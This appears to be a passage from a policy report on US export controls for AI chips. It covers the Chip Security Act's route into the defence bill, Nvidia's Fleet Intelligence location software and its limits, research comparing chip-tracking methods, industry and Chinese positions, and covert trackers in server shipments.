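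By early December 2026 the act was close to entering the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November MIT Technology Review listed it among three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion. On December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The best known of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

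The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the other two. But congressional leaders had not released the text of the package when Faisal wrote on December 4, and they may have changed the committee's wording. Congress also still had to pass the package.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. At the time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

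Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as a voluntary service. According to the investor site Parameter, customers install a program on their own machines, and it works out a location from network data and system information. Nvidia's published screenshots showed IP addresses. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays. Customers can show the results to auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

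Fleet Intelligence gives an honest cloud company a cheap way to prove that its GPUs are where they should be. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and without it, a company with thousands of GPUs would have to show auditors around.

How well the software works against a dishonest owner depends on what it times. If each GPU signs a fresh number and a trusted server measures the delay, the owner can't make a distant chip seem near without breaking into the chip. Nvidia calls the tool secure but does not describe such a procedure in its announcement. An IP address is much weaker evidence, because it shows where a connection enters the internet, and an owner can route traffic through another country. The owner can also easily falsify system information that their own computer collects.

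Coverage is another weakness. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years. The new requirement will raise that figure, but it applies to only one kind of customer. A shell company that buys through a reseller and doesn't rent out its GPUs could fall outside it. A smuggler could also remove the program, and Nvidia would know only that some GPUs had stopped reporting. Nvidia still inspects customers' sites after delivery, which would help if it sent inspectors to the sites where GPUs had stopped reporting.

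Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could serve an American company's local customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, which Nvidia has promised to apply worldwide, address this problem through contracts and customer checks rather than through the hardware.

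Fleet Intelligence also shows customers how busy their GPUs are, so it already collects some of the data a usage log would contain. A usage log would also have to resist tampering by a hostile owner.

### Whether the tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

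Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia made location software compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that the idea is infeasible. The association's word "untested" is fairer, because no public account of Fleet Intelligence includes a test against owners who tried to deceive it.

The article in Tech Policy Press also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers, often in complicated installations with several layers of ownership. This objection applies more to continuous surveillance than to the bill. A verification server can time a signed reply from a chip without details of the installation, and a weekly check would be enough to detect that a shipment had left the country.

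*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison of tracking methods so far. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software, GPS, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. By these criteria, Fleet Intelligence would qualify only if it relied on signed and timed replies rather than IP addresses.

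The three researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. The result is plausible because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can repeat its test for almost nothing. But it depends on the costs and detection rates the researchers assumed, because nobody has operated either system on a large scale against smugglers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up suspicious cases.

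Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but CSET does not expect them to stop smuggling completely, and Feldgoise calls the size of the deterrent effect unknowable. Someone must follow up the leads, and BIS has very limited resources, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. If the bureau monitored a million chips and 0.1% failed to answer each month for innocent reasons, it would get 1,000 false alarms a month. Most would involve only a few broken or disconnected machines at a time, so investigators could start with places where hundreds of chips had stopped responding together. The March 2026 text gives companies a reasonable time to check and repair a mechanism before they have to report a failure.

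### Commercial interests and Chinese objections

Some of the bill's supporters sell products that it would make more valuable. Multibeam, which makes electron-beam machines that can mark individual chips, backs the bill, as does the security company Fortaegis. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* promotes the company's experience of checking locations for regulated businesses and presents export control as a new use for it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a joint report by ASF and GeoComply, argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its real location.

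That argument is sound whoever makes it, and it fits the Malaysian case. But the three companies would benefit from different versions of the law. A requirement for timed replies would create work for GeoComply but none for Multibeam, whose marks can't show where a chip is. Multibeam would benefit mainly if Commerce later required a permanent identifier in the silicon. So the companies' support for the same bill doesn't show that they agree on which mechanism would work.

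China objects to both the features and the law. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors" to its chips, Vietnam Star reports. In July 2026, Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

These objections matter little for smuggled chips, which are not supposed to be in China, but they matter more for chips that Nvidia may sell there legally, such as the H200, whose sales the US government still approves case by case. If Chinese customers believe an American company can monitor their accelerators, they have another reason to buy from Huawei. Customers in other countries may have similar worries, and CSIS asks whether such requirements would preserve international trust in American technology.

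Nvidia used a related argument in August 2025, when some American politicians and commentators suggested putting remote off-switches in exported chips. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This security argument is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check. A hacker who took over an off-switch could shut down a data centre, while one who took over a location server would mainly learn roughly where the chips were. That difference would shrink if a future rule made accelerators stop working whenever they failed a location check.

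A treaty between rival states would also need a different operator, because China would not accept a system in which Nvidia runs the servers and an American agency receives the results. Timed replies could work with servers that each side controls in neutral countries, but the doubts about copied device keys would remain.

### Trackers in the shipments

American authorities have also tracked chips without relying on the chips' own hardware. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report and names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers whose shipments were involved.

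Investigators can add a tracker at the latest possible point, when the finished server is being shipped, without changing any product. The tracker can record the whole journey, whereas an accelerator can respond to a location check only once it is installed and switched on. Trackers can therefore expose the warehouses and middlemen along a smuggling route, which is useful evidence for a prosecution.

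However, the tracker follows the shipment, not the processor. A smuggler who finds it can throw it away or send it to the approved address, and the accelerators will still work. Its main protection is secrecy, so it suits a few suspicious shipments better than a general rule. If every exported server had to contain a tracker, smugglers would know to look for them.
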